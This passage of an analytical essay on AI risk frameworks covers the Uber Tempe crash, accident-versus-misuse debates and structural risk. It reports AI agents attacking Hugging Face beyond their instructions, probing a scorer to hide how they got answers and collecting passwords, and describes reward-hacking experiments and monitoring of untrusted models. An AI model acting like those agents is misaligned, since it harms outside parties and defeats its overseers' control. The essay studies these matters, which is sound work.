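An AI agent that can write code, spend money and give orders to other agents has a good deal of Perrow's interactive complexity. Its developers didn't design its behaviour part by part, so they may not know what it will do in a new situation. Coupling varies much more. A chatbot whose answers a doctor reads before acting is loosely coupled to the patient, while an agent that adjusts a power grid several times a second is tightly coupled to the grid. Whoever deploys an AI system can often choose how much slack to leave, whereas reactor operators mostly cannot. Like the Chernobyl accident, the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment happened during a safety test.

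The lessons of high-reliability theory are harder to apply to AI. Aircraft carrier crews have practised the same operations for decades, and their aircraft change slowly. A frontier developer may replace its main model within months, before anyone has much experience of how the old one failed. Learning from near-misses also works only if people are still able to learn after the first serious failure, and the worst disasters that AI could cause might make that impossible. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes might also try to get around its operators, which a nuclear reactor never does.

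Vaughan's and Rasmussen's work probably applies best to AI, because it is mainly about people. If staff at an AI company see a model misbehave slightly in testing, release it and observe no harm, they can come to regard the misbehaviour as normal, as the shuttle engineers did.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

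The most thorough account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. From the car's own records, the investigators reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
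|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Switched between "still" and "moving along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
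| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally identified the danger, it waited a second in case the alarm was false or Vasquez took over. After that, it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

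In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different, since every part of a system can work as specified and the whole can still kill somebody. The Uber car is a clear example, as it recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### Why the car did not brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the crash a standard example in writing on AI risk with *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The NTSB finished its investigation nine months later, and its findings support only part of their account.

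The car had two emergency braking systems. Volvo had fitted one at the factory, and Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. The second system was part of Uber's own software, and Uber had restricted it because it was concerned about false alarms. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) quotes the investigators' preliminary report of May 2018, which had already given a similar reason, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

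Zwetsloot and Dafoe were probably right that a working brake could have saved Herzberg, but this applies to Volvo's system, not Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's software recognised the emergency too late to stop the car within its limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. A rough calculation from those limits suggests that, even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. The early commentators whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out to correct were therefore partly right to blame the car's perception.

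The claim about motives comes from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and read internal emails. In November 2017 a product manager proposed that passengers should have no more than one "bad experience" per ride at an upcoming demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They gave safety as the reason, writing that sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers. Employees told the reporters that a wish to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had also influenced the decision.

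The engineers may have been both sincere and under pressure. The NTSB did not find that fear of looking worse than competitors led Uber to disable either brake, but it recorded the company's technical reasons without ruling out other motives. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and arranged with Volvo which system's brake commands would take priority. The technical conflict was real, but these changes suggest that Uber could have solved it before the crash if it had thought it important enough.

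### Who was at fault?

Vasquez is the obvious person to blame. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where investigators said she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Her lawyers disputed some of this, saying that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone and that the show was only playing beside her (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

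But she had driven the same route 73 times under the software's control, and people watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works. Other drivers had broken the rule too. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers using phones, retrained nine and fired the other nine. The firings had not solved the problem, as Dekker would have predicted. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, so many more may have used their phones.

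Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record problems. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Weeks later, engineers justified restricting the car's emergency manoeuvres partly on the grounds that the driver could take over. So Uber removed a safeguard on the driver just before it began to rely on the driver more. The self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know when another team had disabled a feature.

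Uber also received a warning days before the crash. Robbie Miller, who ran its self-driving truck operations, wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). Investigators counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. The software could still have been partly at fault, since other drivers are more likely to hit a car that brakes for no reason.

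The crash therefore fits Rasmussen's account better than Perrow's. The software's changing labels erased its record of Herzberg's movements, which is the kind of hidden interaction that Perrow describes. But he reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe, and Uber had not tried very hard. It trained its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about the danger.

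Competition gave Uber a reason to hurry. Its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the driver, while Waymo reported more than 5,500 and General Motors 1,200, according to *New York Times* figures repeated by Business Insider. These figures may not be strictly comparable, because the companies drove on different roads. Uber's managers also feared that Khosrowshahi would close the unit. Waymo and General Motors faced the same competition, so it cannot by itself explain why Uber had no safety division, but it may explain why a company that was behind would be tempted to do without one.

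All these explanations can be true together. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, and Volvo's brake or a second employee in the car might have done so too. Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, took over the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", in a letter that gave no detailed reasons (Polk, 2019). A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

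Some Uber employees had blamed Vasquez much earlier. When they learned that she had been watching television and had a criminal record, they "vilified her", according to Business Insider. Her convictions, for attempted armed robbery and for false statements to obtain unemployment benefits, had nothing to do with how well anyone can watch a self-driving car for hours. A stricter background check would have kept her from being hired, but her replacement would have had the same dull job in the same car.

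### The dispute over the word "accident"

The NTSB labelled its final report a "Highway Accident Report", but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement saying that the crash "was not an accident" because it was "predictable and avoidable".

Many AI researchers divide the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to both words. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) "Misuse" suggests that someone sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. "Accident" suggests bad luck that nobody could have foreseen, which excuses developers who "should have known better". Krueger thinks the typical danger lies between the two, when somewhat selfish people knowingly accept a small chance of disaster in return for a large personal benefit.

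Several researchers replied under the post that calling something an accident does not excuse whoever caused it. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time. If a man drives with his eyes shut on a dare and crashes into a shop, people would naturally say both that he did it accidentally and that it was his fault. Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on the four areas of risk, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. To Shah, the word "structural" is the one that sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

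Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when developers also have incentives to be less careful. Byrnes still wanted a way to tell newcomers that the danger includes AI systems doing what their makers never wanted, because many people assume that any talk of catastrophe is about villains. But he agreed that "accident or misuse" was a bad way to divide the worst risks. If two countries at war both used advanced AI and humanity died in the crossfire, he wouldn't necessarily call that an accident or misuse.

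Byrnes and Shah seem to be right about ordinary English, and Krueger about how contrasting "accident" with "misuse" affects an argument. If every harm must be one or the other, a company that knew the risk and went ahead has to be classed with one that was merely unlucky.

### Between malice and bad luck

Criminal law has more than two categories of fault. Terms differ between countries, but lawyers commonly distinguish the levels below. The examples involve a company that uses an AI agent to run a power grid.

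| Level | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the harm | A manager orders the agent to black out a town in order to hurt people there |
| Oblique intent | Does not want the harm, but knows that it is virtually certain | A manager cuts power to save money, knowing that patients on home ventilators will die |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway | Engineers warn that the agent ignores maintenance records, and the manager runs it regardless |
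| Negligence | Does not notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody checks whether the agent can see the maintenance records |
| Accident without fault | Could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm | A cable fails because of a flaw that no normal inspection would find |

Krueger wrote that a "known side-effect is not an accident". In legal terms, causing one is oblique intent if the side effect is virtually certain, and recklessness if it is only a risk. Real people can be hard to place on this scale of fault. Vasquez was charged in Arizona with negligent homicide, which requires only criminal negligence. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, which requires recklessness but carries a lighter penalty because it doesn't require that anybody die.

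Organisations are even harder to place on the ladder, because it describes one person's state of mind. At Uber, some people knew that the software often misjudged pedestrians, others knew that the brakes were restricted, and others knew that drivers were working alone. If no one put these facts together, perhaps nobody consciously took the whole risk, even though the company had enough information to recognise it.

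A division into good and bad actors has no obvious place for the three middle levels. If a bad actor is someone who wants to do harm, reckless and negligent companies count as good actors and can have access to whatever they like. If the term also covers anyone who is ever careless, it covers nearly everyone, and no government could keep a dangerous technology from all of them. Defenders of the framing could say that trustworthy actors must be both careful and well-meaning. That standard is reasonable, but to apply it a regulator has to keep checking how organisations work, rather than asking who they are or what they want, because careful organisations can become careless.

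The middle levels matter because recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. Suppose that ten well-meaning developers, all of whom would pass a check for malicious intent, each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster within a year is nearly 10%. This is about the same as the chance of an attempted attack when 100,000 people have access to a weapon and one in a million people would try to use it.

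## Misaligned AI: is the system itself a bad actor?

A misaligned AI system is even harder to class as a good or bad actor than a reckless company. If a system pursues goals its developer never intended and harms someone in the process, perhaps the system is the bad actor. The claim that serious harm comes mainly from actors who intend it could then still hold, as long as AI systems count as actors.

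### The machine as an adversary

Shah and colleagues write that the key driver of misuse is that "the user is an adversary", and the key driver of misalignment is that "the AI is an adversary". Their first defence against misalignment is to train the system well, and their second is to treat it like an untrusted insider, such as a bank clerk who may be stealing. The developer gives the system only the permissions its task requires, logs what it does, and has a monitor that uses little compute pass suspicious actions to a more capable one. To test these defences, a team of staff or outsiders deliberately trains or instructs the model to attempt something harmful and sees how far it gets. The method comes from misuse testing, where the same kind of team plays a hostile customer.

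None of this requires the system to wish anybody ill. Their definition of misalignment requires that the system "knowingly" causes harm, but a footnote stretches "knowingly" to cover a bias that works like an instinct, and a harmful action that training has taught the model to treat as good. Few people would call a person malicious on those grounds. Treating the system as an adversary is therefore mostly a planning assumption, like a bridge builder's assumption of a severe storm. It is a stronger assumption, though, because a capable system, unlike a storm, can search for a way around a barrier.

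A misaligned AI system differs from a dishonest clerk in some ways. The threat of dismissal restrains clerks, but penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may teach it to hide the misbehaviour. Shah and colleagues are wary of using monitors in training for this reason. A clerk's colleagues are also separate people, while an AI system's monitor may be another AI system, which might have the same fault, and the two might collude.

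A developer can't withhold a dangerous capability from a misaligned system the way a bank can withhold the vault key from a clerk it distrusts, because the capability is part of the system. The developer can only limit what the system can access. Entrusting powerful AI to a trustworthy company with carefully vetted staff therefore still leaves those staff working alongside an adversary if the AI is misaligned.

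### Does it matter who is in charge?

Rob Bensinger made a related point in a reply to Krueger about someone who tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI system but cannot get it to do what they want. Bensinger would count the resulting disaster as an accident, because "it doesn't actually matter what you wanted to do with the AI" if you can't achieve it. A humanitarian with the same system would get much the same result. If so, checking the motives of AI developers would not protect against systems that nobody can direct.

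A developer's motives still matter somewhat, because a well-meaning one is more likely to test a system and to stop if the tests go badly. Control over an AI is also usually partial, and a would-be dictator might do a great deal of harm with one that follows only nine orders out of ten.

Ngo proposed in a 2024 talk that people should stop sorting cases into misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself, and what follows may look just like misalignment. The technical work overlaps too, since software that monitors models for misbehavior can also monitor users. Finding out whether a model will suddenly change its behavior is a similar problem whether that tendency arose by chance in training or a saboteur planted it.

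Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist cell, a law-breaking corporation or part of a state. Ngo thinks outsiders usually needn't know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. The coalition's size and position matter more. For example, openly available models look dangerous if the worry is terrorists with bioweapons, but they might help everyone else defend themselves against a state's weapons programme, which will have powerful AI anyway.

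This is an improvement on lists of trustworthy and untrustworthy users, because it includes powerful institutions and doesn't depend on finding a human villain. But it still describes a bad actor, though a larger one, so it leaves out failures with no coalition behind them, such as a power grid that fails because a maintenance record is missing. And it does matter who is in charge when someone has to break up the coalition, because arresting its human members works if the AI systems depend on their orders but may achieve little if they don't.

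### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the company Hugging Face, although no person had directed them to.

Nobody had asked for the attack, so it wasn't misuse. This made little difference to the victim, Hugging Face, which had to defend itself before it knew who or what was responsible. That supports Ngo. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), expects malicious people to deploy such swarms of agents deliberately. The defences against those attacks would be much the same. But preventing a repeat of this one is a different problem, because there was no attacker to arrest or refuse as a customer.

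Misalignment fits better. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then went on to the benefits for its task. So the agents had at least some information that they were exceeding their instructions, but their aims had little to do with Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning and found about 1,200 agents communicating without permission, 700 of which joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find agents stealing the answers to their test, but they already had a way to produce an answer to any question.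 Most attacked to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide from it how they had got their answers. OpenAI says that its scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the effort gained them nothing.

It is also hard to say which of the agents were bad. Cotra found some that risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which people usually admire. Some refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". Another hesitated, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Most of the activity came from a single internal research model, so many of the agents that attacked and some of those that refused were probably copies of the same model.

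The agents' situation seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. The company had also not applied the protections it uses for its public products. Its staff had seen warning signs in late May. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack, and says the system in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

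Some critics see these failures as the main problem. Kate Klonick, a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) that describing a brilliant machine escaping its cage flatters the company and leads legislators to focus on switching machines off when they should be considering audits, incident reports and liability. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says the models have no autonomy or intent, and that claiming otherwise lets OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility".

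Weak security can explain how an AI system broke in but not why it tried, although blaming the system can take attention away from its developer. Researchers told Axios, for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's follow-up test gives some support to both sides. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT product, which is a huge effect for a change in surroundings. Yet if 700 agents would have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and one may be enough to start it.

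The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers to call the attack a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and compares it to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The comparison shows that a harmless purpose can lead to a serious attack. But Perrow's term doesn't fit this attack any better than it fit the Uber crash, because a company that leaves its monitoring off during a hacking test hasn't tried very hard to be safe. A Cornell University commission found that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, a level of fault between malice and bad luck.

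The law has difficulty with that middle ground too. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the main British computer-crime offence requires a person to intend to gain unauthorised access. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that, and the statute does not obviously cover a company that was only negligent or reckless in containing its models. American lawyers are asking similar questions about Anthropic as well as OpenAI. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

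In this attack, safeguards held back the victim but not the source, which is a particular problem for the idea of keeping capabilities with trustworthy actors. Mishcon de Reya notes that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI was running its own models with reduced safeguards, as one would expect of a trusted developer testing its product.

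### A bad agent or bad surroundings?

Experimenters can rerun a situation with AI agents and change one thing, which investigators can't do with the Hugging Face incident. These experiments are far cleaner than those with people because each agent can start as an exact copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

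Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

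Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of that difference. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, or 44%. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did. In a later experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. So the procedural sentence seems to account for about two-fifths of the rise, and the example of an accepted cheat for the rest.

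Agents may treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. That is still high, and the example probably also taught agents how to cheat, so punishing a cheat publicly may spread the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

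One test of the "bad apple" theory is whether another qualified person would have done the same. Vaid's experiments apply this test almost literally, with copies of an AI agent in place of other people. Nearly every copy cheats when put in the same position, so replacing an agent that cheated with a fresh copy would achieve very little.

Replacing the model did change the behavior. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Other models fell in between. With one accepted cheat in view, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for another. Whether "the agent" was the problem therefore depends on whether the term means the individual copy or the model. The individual copy was hardly ever the problem, but the model's training made a large difference to how easily its surroundings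 led it to cheat. The differences between models may also depend on the setting, because Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about 16,000 of the agents ran on one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Cheating also didn't last in networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

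Honest agents could also reduce cheating by warning their teammates. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record marked the cheat as accepted. After one warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A developer who looks for a bad agent by testing each one alone would miss nearly all of these effects.

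### A system that obeys is useful to anyone

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that making AI systems do what their operators want can make misuse more dangerous. The paper is about future AI that surpasses people at virtually all mental work. If such a system is misaligned, it might take power from humanity, whoever runs it, because power is useful for almost any goal. But operators might use a system aligned with them to dominate everyone else. Alignment removes some protection against misuse, because operators can't carry out a long and complicated plan with a system they can't direct.

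A simple model relates the two risks. Let *a* be the chance that the operator can direct the system, *m* the chance that an operator who can direct it causes a catastrophe on purpose, and *t* the chance that a system the operator can't direct causes one. The total risk is *am* + (1 − *a*)*t*. Suppose *t* is 30%, and *m* is 2% for a trustworthy operator and 60% for a malicious one.

| Chance that the operator can direct the system | Risk with a trustworthy operator | Risk with a malicious operator |
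|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 33% |
| 50% | 16% | 45% |
| 90% | 5% | 57% |

The operator's character hardly matters in the top row, where Bensinger is nearly right, but it matters a great deal in the bottom row. Progress on alignment therefore makes it more important that the operator is a good actor. With these invented figures, alignment still lowers the overall risk unless the chance of a malicious operator is above about 48%. But if many people have aligned systems, at least one of those people will probably be malicious.

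The trade-off shows up in today's methods too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model is also a better assistant to a poisoner, which the harmlessness training is supposed to prevent. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can undo the harmlessness training. Anyone who has the weights can then get a capable model that does what they ask.

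One reply is that misalignment may be less dangerous than it sounds, because seizing enormous power takes great effort and a system might serve its goals better by more direct means. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that it would take little effort for a system far more capable than people, which could also seek power and pursue its goals directly at the same time. The Hugging Face incident is modest evidence for their view. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

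Another reply is to align the system with everybody, so that there is nobody left to use it against. This works by definition, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that it refutes any claim that alignment must lead to misuse. But in practice, whoever controls the training can replace everybody's goals with their own. Aligning a system only with people's current goals, so that nobody can redirect it later, would make long-term schemes harder, but the system would gradually become misaligned as people's goals change.

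Developers could also build systems that themselves resist misuse, and a system more capable than any human would probably be good at this. But customers mostly want an assistant that does what they ask, and safety researchers want systems that accept correction. A system that accepts correction from its developer will also accept it from a thief who has taken the developer's place. If it refuses everyone's corrections, nobody can repair it when its judgement is wrong. Robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, avoids part of this problem because it doesn't make the system more obedient, but it could lock in badly chosen goals.

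Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put most hope in measures that reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as outside assessments before release and clear liability for harm. They think society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, since laws and rivals can restrain a human operator but could do little about a superior machine that had already escaped human control. That is a reason to prefer the risks of obedient systems, as long as several operators can check one another. A single operator with the only such system might be as hard to restrain as the machine.

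## Structural risk: harm that changing one actor would not prevent

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before a harm. People who worry about misuse look at whoever used the system, while people who worry about accidents look at the system that failed or the engineer who built it. Both groups then favour remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment. But the causes often go back much further, and some earlier ones may be easier to change.

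Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such harms to an avalanche. A skier may set one off, but if the slope is steep enough, almost anyone could have done so. It may then be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than who set off the avalanche. For AI, this means asking how the technology changes people's incentives, and how those incentives change the way people build and use it.

AI can change incentives for the worse even if nobody misuses it and no system fails. If it favours companies that are already large, markets may drift towards monopoly. If it makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to sell, people will lose privacy even if every company obeys the law. In the most dangerous example, a state fears that AI will help a rival find its hidden nuclear missiles, so it has more reason to fire first in a crisis, which could start a war that doesn't involve any AI.

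Incentives also affect which AI systems people are willing to use. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons could go wrong, but he expected that a careful country might accept the danger if a less careful one had.

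Intervening at the last step can still be the right choice. Seat belts, for example, save lives whatever caused the crash. Changing incentives can also be much harder than changing a product, because many parties have to act together. A national legislature can impose one rule on every company, but no authority can do the same to every country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept this, but cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as evidence that countries sometimes manage to act together.

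### Would changing one actor have prevented it?

Shah and colleagues call a harm structural if it "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by correcting the goals or safeguards of a single AI system. The test is to imagine the same events with one of these things changed and ask whether the harm would still happen.

Whether a harm is structural can depend on whether it is defined as a single event or a type of event. Suppose a man uses AI to break into a hospital's network, and patients die as a result. They would have lived if he had not attacked, so the harm from his attack is not structural. But if a hundred people attempt such attacks every year, stopping one of them leaves the hospital almost as likely to be attacked, so the harm from attacks of this kind is structural. A court has to consider the man's attack, while a government planning hospital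 security has to consider all attacks of this kind.

A race between two companies is harder to classify. Suppose each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it rushes and a 1% chance if it tests carefully. If both rush, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one becomes careful, that chance falls to about 11%, so one company can greatly reduce the risk, but more than half of it remains. Now suppose that only the first system released matters, because it captures the whole market. A company that slows down to test will lose to the other, and the risk will stay at 10%. Only this second race clearly meets the test for a structural risk.

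Whether a harm counts as structural under this test depends on which actors are considered and how easily others can replace them. Suppose ten million pupils let a chatbot write their essays and never learn to write. Changing one pupil's behaviour would make no noticeable difference, so the harm is structural if only pupils are considered. But if they all use the same chatbot, its developer could prevent most of the harm by making it coach pupils instead of writing for them, and the harm would not be structural. If pupils would just switch to a rival chatbot, it would be structural after all. A sufficiently powerful government could prevent almost anything, so very few harms are structural if governments are considered.

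The test can also give the wrong answer. If two terrorists, unaware of each other, released the same deadly virus on the same day, stopping either one would not have prevented the pandemic, but it would be odd to call their attacks a structural problem. Shah and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they also describe structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault" and name incentives and culture as the main causes. A better test would also require that the harm would still happen because the situation gives other people reason to act in the same way.

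Under this version, whether a harm is structural also doesn't depend on whether anyone is at fault. Neither company in the race to be first could have prevented the danger alone, but both may have been reckless.

### A category or a perspective

People who disagree about how much AI risk is structural may be using the word differently. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes a category of risks from a perspective on risks. As a category, structural risks are separate from accidents and misuse. The perspective applies to any risk, including accidents and misuse, and involves looking for the incentives that make it more likely. For example, if researchers publish a language model to build their reputations and propagandists then use it to spread lies, the misuse has a structural cause.

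Asking what share of AI risk is structural makes sense only if structural risk is a separate category, because shares have to add up to a whole. Suppose engineers skip a test because of a tight deadline, and either more careful engineers or a later deadline would have prevented the resulting crash. Each change would have prevented 100% of the harm, and together these add up to 200%, so they can't be shares. Someone who treats structural risk as a perspective can still ask how much a later deadline would reduce crashes and what it would cost, which is usually what a government needs to know.

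*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) reports that some researchers claim most AI risks are inherently structural. This is hardly surprising if "structural" describes a perspective, since incentives lie behind nearly everything people do. The claim is much bolder if the word describes a category of risk, and it might then justify moving money from security to new institutions.

Kilian sorts structural risks by what comes first:

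- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing norms or pressures that lead to a danger. Software developers have a custom of publishing their work, for instance, and may release a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology, which then changes society. The example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which many people blame for political polarisation.
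- **Deleterious feedback loops** occur when each drives the other. One company releases a model early, its rival cuts testing to catch up, and the first company hurries even more.

Kilian admits that deciding which came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The classification is useful for finding possible structural risks, but not for counting them. It includes someone using AI to design a biological weapon, which is plainly misuse. The social media example is also weaker than it looks, because the belief that algorithms polarise people can be widespread without being true.

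### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most detailed structural argument about AI. They claim that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to seize power. They use "alignment" for whole societies as well as machines, meaning how well a system satisfies what people want. Their argument has six steps:

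1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and shopping, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both of these influences will weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
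5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

### Do societies serve people because they need them?

For over a century, about 60% of America's national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its economy. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn money, without having to care about coffee drinkers, and customers can buy it because they earn money too.

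States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems generated the state's revenue and enforced its orders, elections might continue while the government lost much of its reason to listen to voters.

But a society can need people without serving their interests. Slave owners depended entirely on the labour of the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done terrible things, and claim only that dependence limits the damage, because a society that destroys the people it needs will eventually fail. On this reading, the protection that AI would remove is minimal. Many people live far better than it guarantees, so something else must be supporting them, such as law, habit or sympathy.

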